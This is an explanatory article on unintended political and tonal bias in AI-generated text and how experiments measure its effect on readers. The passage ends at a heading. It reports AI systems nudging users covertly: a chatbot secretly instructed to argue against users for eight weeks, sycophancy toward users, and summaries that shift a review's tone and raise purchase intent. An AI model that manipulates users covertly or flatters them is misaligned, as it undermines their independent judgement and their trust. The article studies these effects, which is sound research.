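# Unintended bias in AI-generated text and its influence on readers

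## What unintended bias in generated text is and how its effect on readers is measured

Unintended bias in AI-generated text is a systematic tilt that the user did not ask for, such as favoring one side of a dispute or portraying a group unflatteringly. It can occur without any false statement. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that went down well but contained some disputed claims. A writer can put both facts in one sentence in either order. Ending on the claims leaves the reader with the controversy, while ending on the audience's response leaves the reader with the good reception.

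All text involves choices of wording, emphasis and order, usually called framing, and this includes text from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A summary of a strike, for example, has to begin somewhere, leave something out and use some word for the strikers. A single slanted sentence therefore proves little, because bias is a pattern across many answers. Phan and colleagues point out that each framing device in the pattern may be defensible by itself, which makes the slant hard to detect for a user who sees one answer at a time.

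### Falsehood, prompted bias and propaganda

Unintended bias has several names. Phan and colleagues call it covert political bias, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) call it latent bias in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, and some papers use "implicit". "Unintended" here means that the user asked a neutral question and did not request the bias. A developer may still have steered the model on purpose, and Shu and colleagues count the result of such steering as latent bias too.

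Fact-checking can catch a wrong date, but it does not expose this kind of bias. An account of a protest that has three sentences on the demands and one on the damage may contain no factual errors.

Prompted bias is the slant in text from a model that was told to take a side. Default output is what a model writes in response to a neutral request. Experimenters often use prompted bias because it gives them a strong, known slant to test. Their results show how slanted text can affect readers, but not whether ordinary output is that slanted. Shu and colleagues tested both default summaries of historical events and summaries from a model they had first seeded with liberal or conservative opinions from survey data.

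Unintended bias in generated text can push readers the same way propaganda does, without anyone wanting it to. Propagandists may well use language models too, but they prompt for biased text to serve an aim.

### Latent persuasion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "latent persuasion" in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, which reports an experiment with a writing assistant. Latent persuasion occurs when a model produces some opinions more often than others and its users shift toward the more frequent ones. The idea extends earlier research on defaults, which found that people tend to choose whichever option a form or menu makes easiest. Similarly, a system that offers ready-made sentences makes some views easier to express than others.

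In an ordinary campaign, a persuader chooses a message and delivers it to an audience, so an investigator can look for the client, the brief and the budget. Latent persuasion has no client, brief or budget to find. Jakesch and colleagues add that a preselected menu option is at least visible, whereas a preference built into a language model may be opaque to users, policymakers and even its developers. The model may favour certain views by accident, and those views may vary with the user, the product and the context. The model can also influence other people who read what the user wrote with its help.

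A developer can easily be unaware of a model's bias because nobody specifies in advance which opinions its text will contain. Those opinions emerge from several stages of work, often done by different teams, and bias can enter at each stage.

### Where bias enters

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, so the selection of documents shapes which continuations it treats as likely. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political lean of such collections. They drew random samples from the training text of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their training sets do not overlap. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average,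 5.4% of the pretraining documents had a political lean, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The classification method missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

The researchers also compared the documents' stances with the models' own answers. They took 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, wrote 72 versions of each, and put every version to the models 30 times. They then computed how consistently each model supported or opposed positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. The stances of the documents and the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

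Ceron and colleagues describe this only as an association. In their data, the training collections have such similar political stances (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably correlate well even with a collection it was not trained on. The results are consistent with models acquiring their political leanings from pretraining text, but only an experiment that changed the text and retrained the model could establish this.

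After pretraining, developers teach the model how to answer, a stage called post-training. They show it sample conversations, then adjust it toward answers that raters prefer. Ceron and colleagues examined two post-training sets for OLMo 3, the one family with open post-training data. About 2.5% of the documents were political, a smaller share than in pretraining, but the imbalance among them was steeper, with roughly 4.5 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in one set and 6.3 in the other.

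Raters introduce biases of their own. Human judgments are slow to collect, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them and score answers in bulk. If two answers receive scores r₁ and r₂, the standard formula gives the probability that a rater would prefer the first as e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a small constant bonus for one sort of answer affects every comparison between that sort and another.

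*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model keeps some of the values of the pretrained language model it is built from. The study had ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same human preferences, but the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version variants of "Freedom". Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher than Llama-based models did, and Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher. The pattern reversed across 27 negatively worded versions, such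 as those asking for "the worst thing ever", as expected if the scores reflect what each model treats as good.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the probabilities in the pretrained models. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models on different base models with identical data and settings. A company that picks a base model for its performance therefore also gets a set of values that no one chose. However, these measurements cover only one-word answers, and a lean toward "freedom" over "love" may look different in whole paragraphs of advice.

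Bias can also enter at two stages after training. First, a developer or platform gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see, and changing it can quickly change the model's output. Shu and colleagues cite Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which generated racist and antisemitic material on the social network X after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. Second, a chatbot that searches the web can pass on the slant of the pages it retrieves, regardless of how it was trained.

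### A tilt toward what already exists

Most research on bias in generated text looks for left or right political leanings, or for stereotypes. *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (Wynes, Shah and Milardović, 2026) instead tests for a lean toward existing arrangements. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a news report on the study, describes one pair of test questions. In the first, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it. The chatbot advises keeping it.

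The researchers built 24 scenarios by crossing four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off in each scenario from 1% to 100% in whole percentages, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This produced 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The answers favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new.

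ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a go-ahead were on average 7.5 times higher for existing plans, although the rate only roughly doubled, from 34% to 70%. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not, so 70% is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.3, and 34% is odds of 34 to 66, or 0.5. The ratio between these pooled odds is only about 4.5, so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares matched prompts. Which chatbot was answering accounted for 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

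The result is solid for policy dilemmas and much weaker elsewhere. The University of Waterloo's announcement, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), presents the tendency as affecting chatbot advice in general. According to ScholarPeer, the researchers saw no strong sign of it in recipes or home heating, and they call one of their findings on electric cars tentative.

An earlier study found something similar in moral advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), the models endorsed inaction more strongly than people did. For example, PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*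 reports that the models tended to recommend against legalising a controversial practice that would benefit public health when this meant leaving things as they were. Most models also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice flipped with the wording of the question. Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and fine-tuning appeared to be the likely source. If so, this tilt has a different origin from the love-and-freedom difference, which was there before any preference training.

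In the turbine example, advising against a new pause and advising against its repeal both amount to "no", so a chatbot that tends to say "no" could give both answers without favoring existing policy.

### Biased compared with what

Every claim of bias needs a baseline, a text or treatment to compare the output with. When a model summarises or rewrites something, the natural baseline is the source text. Researchers can compare the two for tone, claims and omissions to show that the model added or removed a slant. Some difference is unavoidable, because a summary has to leave things out. The comparison does not establish that the source was fair, so it would find no added slant in a faithful summary of a one-sided press release.

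A question like "What happened in the Seattle General Strike?" has no single source to compare a chatbot's answer with, so Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia. The comparison is realistic, since many people would otherwise have read the Wikipedia article, but it has no fixed neutral point. If a chatbot's account is to the left of Wikipedia's, the chatbot may lean left, the article may lean right, or both may be on the same side of a third account left out of the comparison.

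Testing with mirrored questions requires no outside text. The tester gives the model the same request about two opposed subjects and compares the answers. Phan and colleagues, for instance, pair socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan. This method is good at exposing double standards, such as when the model refuses a request about one subject but fully answers it about the other. However, it depends on the two subjects being truly comparable. Two presidents have different records, so an honest account of each may contain unequal amounts of criticism. This is one reason people disagree about what neutrality requires.

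Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that a language model's answers can change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)". A difference between two single answers may therefore reflect trivial wording rather than bias. Repeating each question in many versions, as Ceron and colleagues did, guards against this.

Public opinion is the remaining standard in common use. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) put 493 questions from American opinion surveys to seven reward models and converted the scores for the possible answers into percentages, as if each model were a population of respondents. The distance between those percentages and a real group's answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, measures how well the model matches that group. The models consistently matched some groups better than others, and came closest to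 people from the American South with less formal education. This seems surprising given the left-leaning training text that Ceron and colleagues counted. However, the two studies looked at different models, and Ceron and colleagues measured the share of left-leaning documents in a collection rather than closeness to a demographic group.

Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, in *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, used the same kind of baseline internationally, comparing chatbot answers on climate change with the People's Climate Vote 2024, a survey run by the United Nations Development Programme and Oxford. They found no significant bias toward particular demographic groups. Researchers can use a survey baseline to see whose views the output resembles, but not whose views are right. Elle stresses that the survey questions have no "correct" answers, but on a factual question, agreeing with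 the majority may even be a fault.

A study's main finding can depend on the baseline it uses. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses a study that found chatbots 49% more sycophantic than humans, meaning more willing to side with the user. The humans were advice columnists and strangers on the forum site Reddit. Someone in a quarrel might otherwise have turned to a friend, and friends may take sides more readily than columnists or strangers do.

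### Measuring whether readers' views move

Finding bias in a text does not show that it changed anyone's opinion. Researchers test that with experiments, and they must assign texts to readers at random, because readers who chose the chatbot's text might have held different opinions from the start. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them larger than chance would produce comes from the text.

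In a between-group design, each participant reads one version of the text and then answers questions, and researchers compare the groups' averages. Shu and colleagues did this with 1,912 Americans, scoring opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). In a before-and-after design, researchers question the same people twice. This can detect smaller shifts because each person's answers are compared with their own earlier ones, but the first round of questions may alert participants to the study's purpose or make them stick to their first answers. It still requires a control group because people can change their answers for reasons unrelated to the text. Participants may also say what they think the experimenter wants to hear. To reduce that risk, Jakesch and colleagues did not put their main opinion question directly after the writing task.

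Studies use different scales, and a shift of four points means little until one knows how widely the answers spread. Cohen's d puts results on a common footing. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

In an invented example, a thousand people rate their support for rent control from 0 to 100. Half first read a chatbot's summary of the subject, and their average rating is 54. The other half first read an encyclopedia entry, and their average is 50. The standard deviation is 20, so the effect size is d = 4/20 = 0.2. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

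A d of 0.2 means that the groups overlap heavily. If you pick one person at random from each, the chatbot reader will show the higher support about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the text had made no difference. You can't tell from d how the change is spread among readers. Everyone may have moved by four points, or one reader in ten may have moved by forty while the rest didn't move. You also can't tell from d alone whether a result is due to chance. A gap of four points would rarely arise by chance with 500 people in each group, but it easily could with 50.

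### Small effects and large audiences

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. With an audience of that size, effects that are negligible in a single conversation can add up. Suppose one user in a hundred, or 12 million people, asks about a contested law in a given week, and the answers shift their average opinion by only 0.05 standard deviations (d = 0.05). If their opinions started out evenly balanced in a bell-shaped spread, about 2% of them, or 240,000 people, would cross the midpoint, which could matter in a close vote.

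The overall effect of bias on readers depends on its direction as well as its size. Newspapers with different slants partly offset one another, while a single model's slant reaches all its users. Switching to a competitor may not help much, since the choice of chatbot had little effect on the status-quo results and the training collections were similar.

The calculation above assumes that people read the answer as attentively as paid study participants and that the shift in opinion outlasts the session, neither of which can be checked from user counts. It also ignores everything else people hear about the law that week. A change in opinion does not necessarily change a vote or a purchase, either. The Waterloo researchers measured what chatbots advised and still plan to study whether anyone follows the advice. Tappin's point about comparison also applies here, because the social effect of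 a slanted answer depends on what the person would have read or heard instead. A mildly slanted summary may be more balanced than the fiercely partisan website someone would otherwise have visited.

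## AI summaries of historical events compared with Wikipedia

People who want to look up an old strike or protest have long turned to Wikipedia, and many now ask a chatbot instead. Shu and colleagues at Yale and Rutgers tested whether this change of source affects readers' opinions. Their experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026, compares default AI output with output prompted to be biased, using the same events, questions and scale. The team preregistered the experiment by recording their plan in advance.

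### Two events in four versions

The participants read about two American events. In February 1919, about 65,000 workers in Seattle stopped work for five days in the country's first general strike, which failed. In 1968, a coalition of student groups called the Third World Liberation Front campaigned for universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of color, and many universities set up Ethnic Studies departments as a result.

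The researchers chose events that most people know little about. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) quotes the study's senior author, Daniel Karell, as saying that famous events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because many people already hold firm views on them. The results therefore apply best to subjects that readers don't yet have firm views on.

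In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) explain how they made the texts. This companion paper appears to draw on the same experiment but examines what readers learned. For the default version, they told GPT-4o, then the latest model behind ChatGPT, that it was a historian and teacher, and asked it for a summary. For the slanted versions, they gave it a system prompt made up of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, with consistently liberal or consistently conservative answers. They used the same answers for both events, so the model had to carry those opinions into its account of each event. For the human-written version, they lightly edited the Wikipedia articles to match the length of the AI texts.

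The AI summaries were factually accurate but framed the events differently from Wikipedia. Their sentences also tended to be shorter, and they scored as easier to read on two standard readability formulas.

All versions contained the facts needed to answer a short quiz. Beyond that common core they could select different details.

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 1,912 participants to one version of the texts. Participants read about both events in that version, starting with the student protests. The researchers told half the participants whether an AI or a human had written the texts. After each text, participants gave their views on related present-day issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice.

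### Opinions after reading

The outcome was each person's average across the two events, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version read | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| AI, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| AI, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |

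All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant, and each event gave similar results when analysed separately.

The default summaries had a small effect. Because d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a difference of 0.10 and a d of 0.14 imply a standard deviation among readers of about 0.7, seven times the difference. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default summaries has about a 54% chance of being more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader. For the liberal version, the chance is about 58%. Both figures are calculated as Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

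The default summaries moved the average stance from 3.47 to 3.57 on a scale where 3 is moderate and 4 is somewhat liberal. Both averages are about halfway between the two, so Shu and colleagues make the change sound larger than it was when they describe it as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one. The default summaries had an effect similar in size to that of the conservative summaries, but only about half that of the liberal ones, so the paper's claim that latent and prompted bias have comparable influence holds only for the conservative version.

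### How firm the default result is

With about 478 people per group, an effect size (d) of 0.14 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.13, so the data are compatible with a true effect from almost nothing to about 0.27. The liberal version's effect is much further from zero.

The effect of the default summaries compared with Wikipedia also loses statistical significance when liberal, moderate and conservative readers are analyzed separately. The liberal version moved all three groups, by 0.205, 0.177 and 0.190 points respectively.

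One possible reason is that the groups are smaller. A group with a third of the sample has a margin of error about 1.7 times as wide as the full sample's, so a shift of 0.2 could still be detectable where a shift of 0.1 would not. However, Shu and colleagues also ran Bayesian tests, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", and found moderate support for "no effect" in every group.

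A summary could hardly move the whole sample without moving anyone in it, so there may have been small effects within the groups that these tests were too weak to detect. Alternatively, the default condition may by chance have received a slightly larger share of liberal readers, which would raise its overall average but not the averages within each group. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, but a small one could produce a difference of 0.10. The experiment gives good evidence that a liberal framing can move readers of all political views, and weaker evidence that GPT-4o's default summaries did so.

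The size of the measured bias also depends on the baseline, and Karell and colleagues do not regard Wikipedia, or any source, as unbiased. If the midpoint between the two deliberately slanted versions (3.515) were treated as neutral instead, the default summaries would be 0.055 points to the liberal side and Wikipedia 0.045 points to the conservative side. The midpoint is no better as a definition of neutrality, since the two slants may not have been equally strong.

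The experiment also lacked a control group that read no text. Readers of the default summaries ended up more liberal than Wikipedia readers, but the experiment can't show whether the summaries moved people to the left, Wikipedia moved them to the right, or both moved them in the same direction by different amounts.

Readers who suspect a Wikipedia article of bias can look up who changed it and how, but a chatbot's summary has no such edit history. The opinion scores do not measure this advantage of Wikipedia. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), a press release on the study, Karell contrasts Wikipedia's emphasis on transparent editing with the opaque development of chatbots.

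### Why the conservative version mainly moved conservatives

The conservative summaries shifted conservative readers 0.173 points to the right. They had no statistically significant effect on moderates or liberals, and for liberals the Bayesian tests gave strong evidence of no effect.

Dolan suggests that people accept information that fits their beliefs and resist information that doesn't, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. This would explain why liberals did not respond to the conservative text, but not why the liberal text moved conservatives almost as far as it moved liberals.

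Shu and colleagues tentatively attribute this result to the model instead. If GPT-4o already leans liberal, a request for a conservative account works against that tendency. The conservative summaries may therefore have been less persuasive than the liberal ones, convincing only readers who were inclined to agree.

The choice of events may also explain the pattern. In both, workers or minority students made demands, and even a conservative account has to report what they wanted and why. A tax revolt or a campaign against gun control might have produced the reverse pattern. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing such events and by having conservative historians write some of the texts. If the human-written versions moved moderates and liberals too, the problem would be the model's writing.

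### What readers learned

Karell and colleagues found that participants learned more from the AI summaries than from Wikipedia. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on each event, and those who had read the default summaries scored higher. The effect size was 0.48, which means that a random reader of the AI text would outscore a random Wikipedia reader about 63% of the time. An earlier experiment with 193 people compared an AI summary of the Seattle strike with a blog post by experts at the University of Washington and also found an effect size of 0.48. That comparison favored the AI summary because the researchers had told the model which questions to answer. In the larger study, they wrote the questions after the summaries had been generated, with ChatGPT's help, and chose ones that could be answered from every version.

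The gain did not depend on whether readers knew that an AI had written the text. It also appeared across levels of income, education and digital literacy. The one possible exception was Black participants, whose estimated gain was positive but uncertain, perhaps because there were only 115.

Readers learned the facts as well from slanted AI summaries as from neutrally requested ones. Readers of both the liberal and the conservative versions outscored Wikipedia readers, and those who read the conservative version scored slightly higher than readers of the other two AI texts. A reader could therefore learn more about the strike while being nudged toward one side, and a quiz on the facts would detect only the gain in knowledge.

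These results also help address a weakness in the opinion study. The default summaries differed from Wikipedia in readability as well as slant, and a clearer account of the protesters' aims might have won the protesters more sympathy even if it didn't favour them. Readability could therefore explain some of the default summaries' effect, but it can't explain the 0.31-point gap between the liberal and conservative versions, because the same model wrote both and readers learned the facts well from both.

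Other research is less favourable to AI summaries for learning. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments by researchers from Wharton and New Mexico State, with more than 10,000 participants. People who used a chatbot to learn about subjects such as gardening or health learned faster than those who searched the web, but their knowledge was shallower and the advice they later wrote contained fewer facts. The studies measured different things. Karell and colleagues gave everyone a finished text and tested recall straight away, whereas the web searchers in the other experiments had to find and combine sources themselves, which takes longer and may teach more. Recognising the right answer on a quiz is also easier than explaining a subject to someone else.

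### Other events, other models and longer use

Because two events are a narrow basis for claims about history in general, Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise a wider range of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. Its default summaries again tended toward liberal framing. The tendency persisted when they removed the instruction to act as a historian and teacher, so the role did not cause it. These checks tested the framing of the summaries but not their effect on readers. The events also stay close to labour and racial conflict, where it can be hard to say whether sympathy for the victims of a riot is a political slant.

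The same model can show a different bias on other historical topics. González Cantera and Bonacchi questioned ChatGPT-4o in Spanish and English about three memorial sites connected with dictatorships: the Valley of the Fallen in Spain, the ESMA Museum in Argentina and the Monument to Salvador Allende in Chile. They found that its answers tended to favour prevailing views, capitalism and the government's position. Far-right rhetoric often reinforced this tendency, especially in the Spanish answers. They closely analysed the wording of answers about three sites, so their study gives no rate of bias to compare with the American results. Their findings are still evidence against describing GPT-4o as simply liberal about the past.

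Other chatbots may lean in other directions. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and rated how positive each description was. The ratings varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the request. Even American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values. Users may therefore get a different slant on the same person from different chatbots.

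No exact replication of the history experiment with a newer model seems to have appeared. The closest recent evidence compares AI summaries of news with the original articles. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries by AI browsers were on the whole less politically biased than their sources, but shifted to the left on a few topics. Among neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% received a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. For neutral articles on abortion, the figures were 10% and 4%.

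Shu and colleagues asked participants for their opinions only right after reading, so the shift may have faded within days. However, Karell told Yale University that the effects "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts, and told Dolan that this would need further research.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested repeated exposure to deliberately prompted bias. The field experiment assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One was instructed to argue against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing this. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations.

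The eight-week effect is about a quarter of what Shu and colleagues measured after two short texts, which suggests that effects do not simply add up over time. The comparison is loose, however, because Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy and may rarely have discussed the subject in their ordinary use of the chatbot, whereas everyone in the history experiment read about the subject and then answered questions on it. Kalla also compared the persuasive chatbot with an unmodified one. If the unmodified chatbot has a slant of its own, both groups received it in some form, so the study did not measure how eight weeks of that default slant affect a reader.

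## Summaries that change the tone of a source or describe people by stereotype

Readers can check a summary for slant by comparing it with its source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 1,000 news interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Four models summarised every text: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, two small versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The team first analysed only the texts, then tested whether a change of tone affects what people say they would buy.

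### Counting changes of tone

A fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then calculated the framing-change fraction, φ:

φ = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

Here n is the number of texts, and I is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. So φ is the share of summaries whose tone differs from the source's.

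GPT-3.5-turbo changed the tone of 24.8% of the interviews it summarized (φ). Summaries were more positive than the interview in 14.2% of cases, with 11.2% going from negative to neutral, 2.9% from neutral to positive and 0.1% from negative to positive. They were more negative in 10.6% of cases, with 8.6% going from neutral to negative, 1.9% from positive to neutral and 0.1% from positive to negative. These shifts largely offset each other, leaving a net tilt of only 3.6 percentage points toward the positive.

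The same sums for all four models give this picture:

| Model | Interviews, more positive | Interviews, more negative | Reviews, more positive | Reviews, more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.2% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.0% | 10.1% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 16.4% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Phi-3-mini shows the clearest shift in one direction, with 21.2% of its review summaries turning a positive review into a neutral one. Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to downplay praise in reviews. For the other three models, however, changes in the two directions nearly cancel out, because negative reviews also became neutral. Changes that cancel out over a thousand summaries can still mislead someone who reads only one, but they don't push readers as a whole in one direction.

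Some of the changes are probably mistakes by GPT-4o-mini. In a test on 500 Amazon reviews, its tone labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made mistakes at that rate independently on source and summary, the two labels would differ in about 15% of cases even if no summary had changed the tone (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). Three of the four models had a φ between 14.5% and 16% on reviews. Mistakes probably cause fewer than 15% of labels to differ, because a source and its summary share much of their content and may lead to the same mistake, so the mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. The test covered only reviews, so GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on interviews is unknown.

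Even when the labels are correct, it can be unclear whether a summary is flawed. One customer praised a Samsung tablet for its price, apps and speed, complained about its storage, speakers and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary focused on the faults and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. A person might well have summarised the review the same way, since the customer was returning the tablet.

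One peer reviewer of the revised paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, similarly objected that some of the changes may be reasonable editorial judgement, and asked how human summarisers would score. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the customer's verdict, but agreed that they could not tell from their study whether people would do better. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether 24.8% is high for a summary of an interview.

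### Too much weight on the beginning

A summary can also distort a text by covering one part of it more than the rest. If a review opens with praise and ends with criticism, for example, a summary of the opening will sound favourable. To detect this, Alessa and colleagues cut each source into three equal parts. They used a language model to convert each part, and the summary, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two such lists is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings. The primacy score, ψ, compares these similarities:

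ψ = (1/n) × Σ I(s_b > s_m + 0.05)

In this formula, s_b is the summary's similarity to the beginning of the source and s_m is its similarity to the middle. The score is the share of summaries for which s_b exceeds s_m by more than 0.05. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.1% on interviews and 7.6% on reviews, and the other models scored between 4.0% and 7.4%.

The score leaves out the end of the source, and the researchers chose the 0.05 threshold as a rule of thumb. Interviews also tend to open by introducing the guest and the subject, so even a good summary may resemble the opening more than the middle.

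### Newer models and attempted fixes

All four models date from 2024 or earlier. During peer review, the team added two models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-27B, and both changed the tone more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. On interviews, φ was 45.9% for Qwen and 41.9% for Gemma; on reviews, it was 27.8% and 26.5%. Their primacy scores, between 13.0% and 23.7%, were also higher. In the version published in December 2025, Alessa and colleagues report averages of 26.42% for changes of tone and 10.12% for primacy across all six models and both kinds of text.

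The newer figures aren't broken down by direction, so they don't show whether Qwen and Gemma tilt positive or negative. Neither model is close to the best chatbots of late 2026. The study of AI browsers in the previous section is more recent, but it measured the political lean of news summaries, which can change while the tone stays the same.

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways of preventing the changes. In one, the model summarised the beginning, middle and end of the source separately, using at most a third of the total length for each. With Llama-3-8B, this made summaries of reviews cover their sources better, raising the average similarity to the three parts from 0.843 to 0.910. But the primacy score rose from 7.0% to 15.1%, because similarity to the beginning increased slightly more than similarity to the middle. The share of interview summaries with a changed tone also rose, from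 21.9% to 26.6%.

Other methods change decoding, the step in which a model picks each next word from candidates with different probabilities. Cutting the weight of negative words to 0.3 of its normal value gave Llama-3-8B its lowest φ on reviews, 13.6% instead of 14.5%. That difference of nine summaries in a thousand could easily be chance, and the primacy score rose to 18.4%. The method also has its own bias, since a faithful summary of a complaint needs negative words. Another method, Mirostat, adjusts the randomness of word choice to keep the text about equally unpredictable throughout. It reduced φ on reviews to 13.8% but raised it on interviews to 31.3%.

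The simplest method was to tell the model to be unbiased and preserve the original sentiment. This lowered Llama-3-8B's φ on interviews slightly, from 21.9% to 21.0%, but raised the smaller Llama model's φ on reviews from 14.9% to 24.0%. The methods helped most where φ was highest. For Phi-3-mini on reviews, several of them lowered it from 34.5% to about 23%.

These comparisons may be flawed. Five differently worded prompts all raised Llama-3-8B's primacy score on reviews from 7.0% to about 22%. Such similar results suggest that something the five had in common, perhaps longer summaries, caused the increase. The same thing could explain Qwen's and Gemma's high primacy scores.

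### From a changed tone to a purchase

The peer reviewer also pointed out that the team had assumed, without testing, that altered summaries affect people's decisions. The researchers then tested this with 70 participants, as UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes. They picked summaries that made neutral or negative reviews of products, such as a headset or a radio, sound positive. Participants who read these summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. Alessa and colleagues also report that the summaries raised the price people were willing to pay by 4.5%.

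In the university's announcement, the first result is that customers were "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, an increase of about 62% relative to 52%.

This large effect applies only to the summaries the researchers selected for their extreme changes. In the earlier measurements, about 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase over all summaries would be about 1.3 points. Summaries that made reviews sound worse would offset part of that. The figure could be higher for newer models, which change the tone more often.

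The experiment also compared short summaries with full reviews. A summary may make a product more appealing simply because it is quick and clear. The AI summaries in the history experiment were similarly easier to read than Wikipedia. A third group that read faithful summaries would have separated the effect of the changed tone from the effect of reading any summary.

Shopping sites usually summarise many reviews of a product at once, which can also introduce bias. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The summaries pick out recurring themes, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do, so they create common themes and strongly influence the tone attached to them. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, a version of the paper, reports that sellers who manipulated their reviews got more positive summaries than other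 sellers with similar average ratings. Their sales ranks also improved more than their competitors' after Amazon introduced the summaries. This evidence comes from real sales, unlike the answers of the 70 participants, but the cause is less certain because the researchers had to infer which products had fake reviews from indirect signs, such as whether Amazon itself was the seller.

### Reading the summary before or after the reviews

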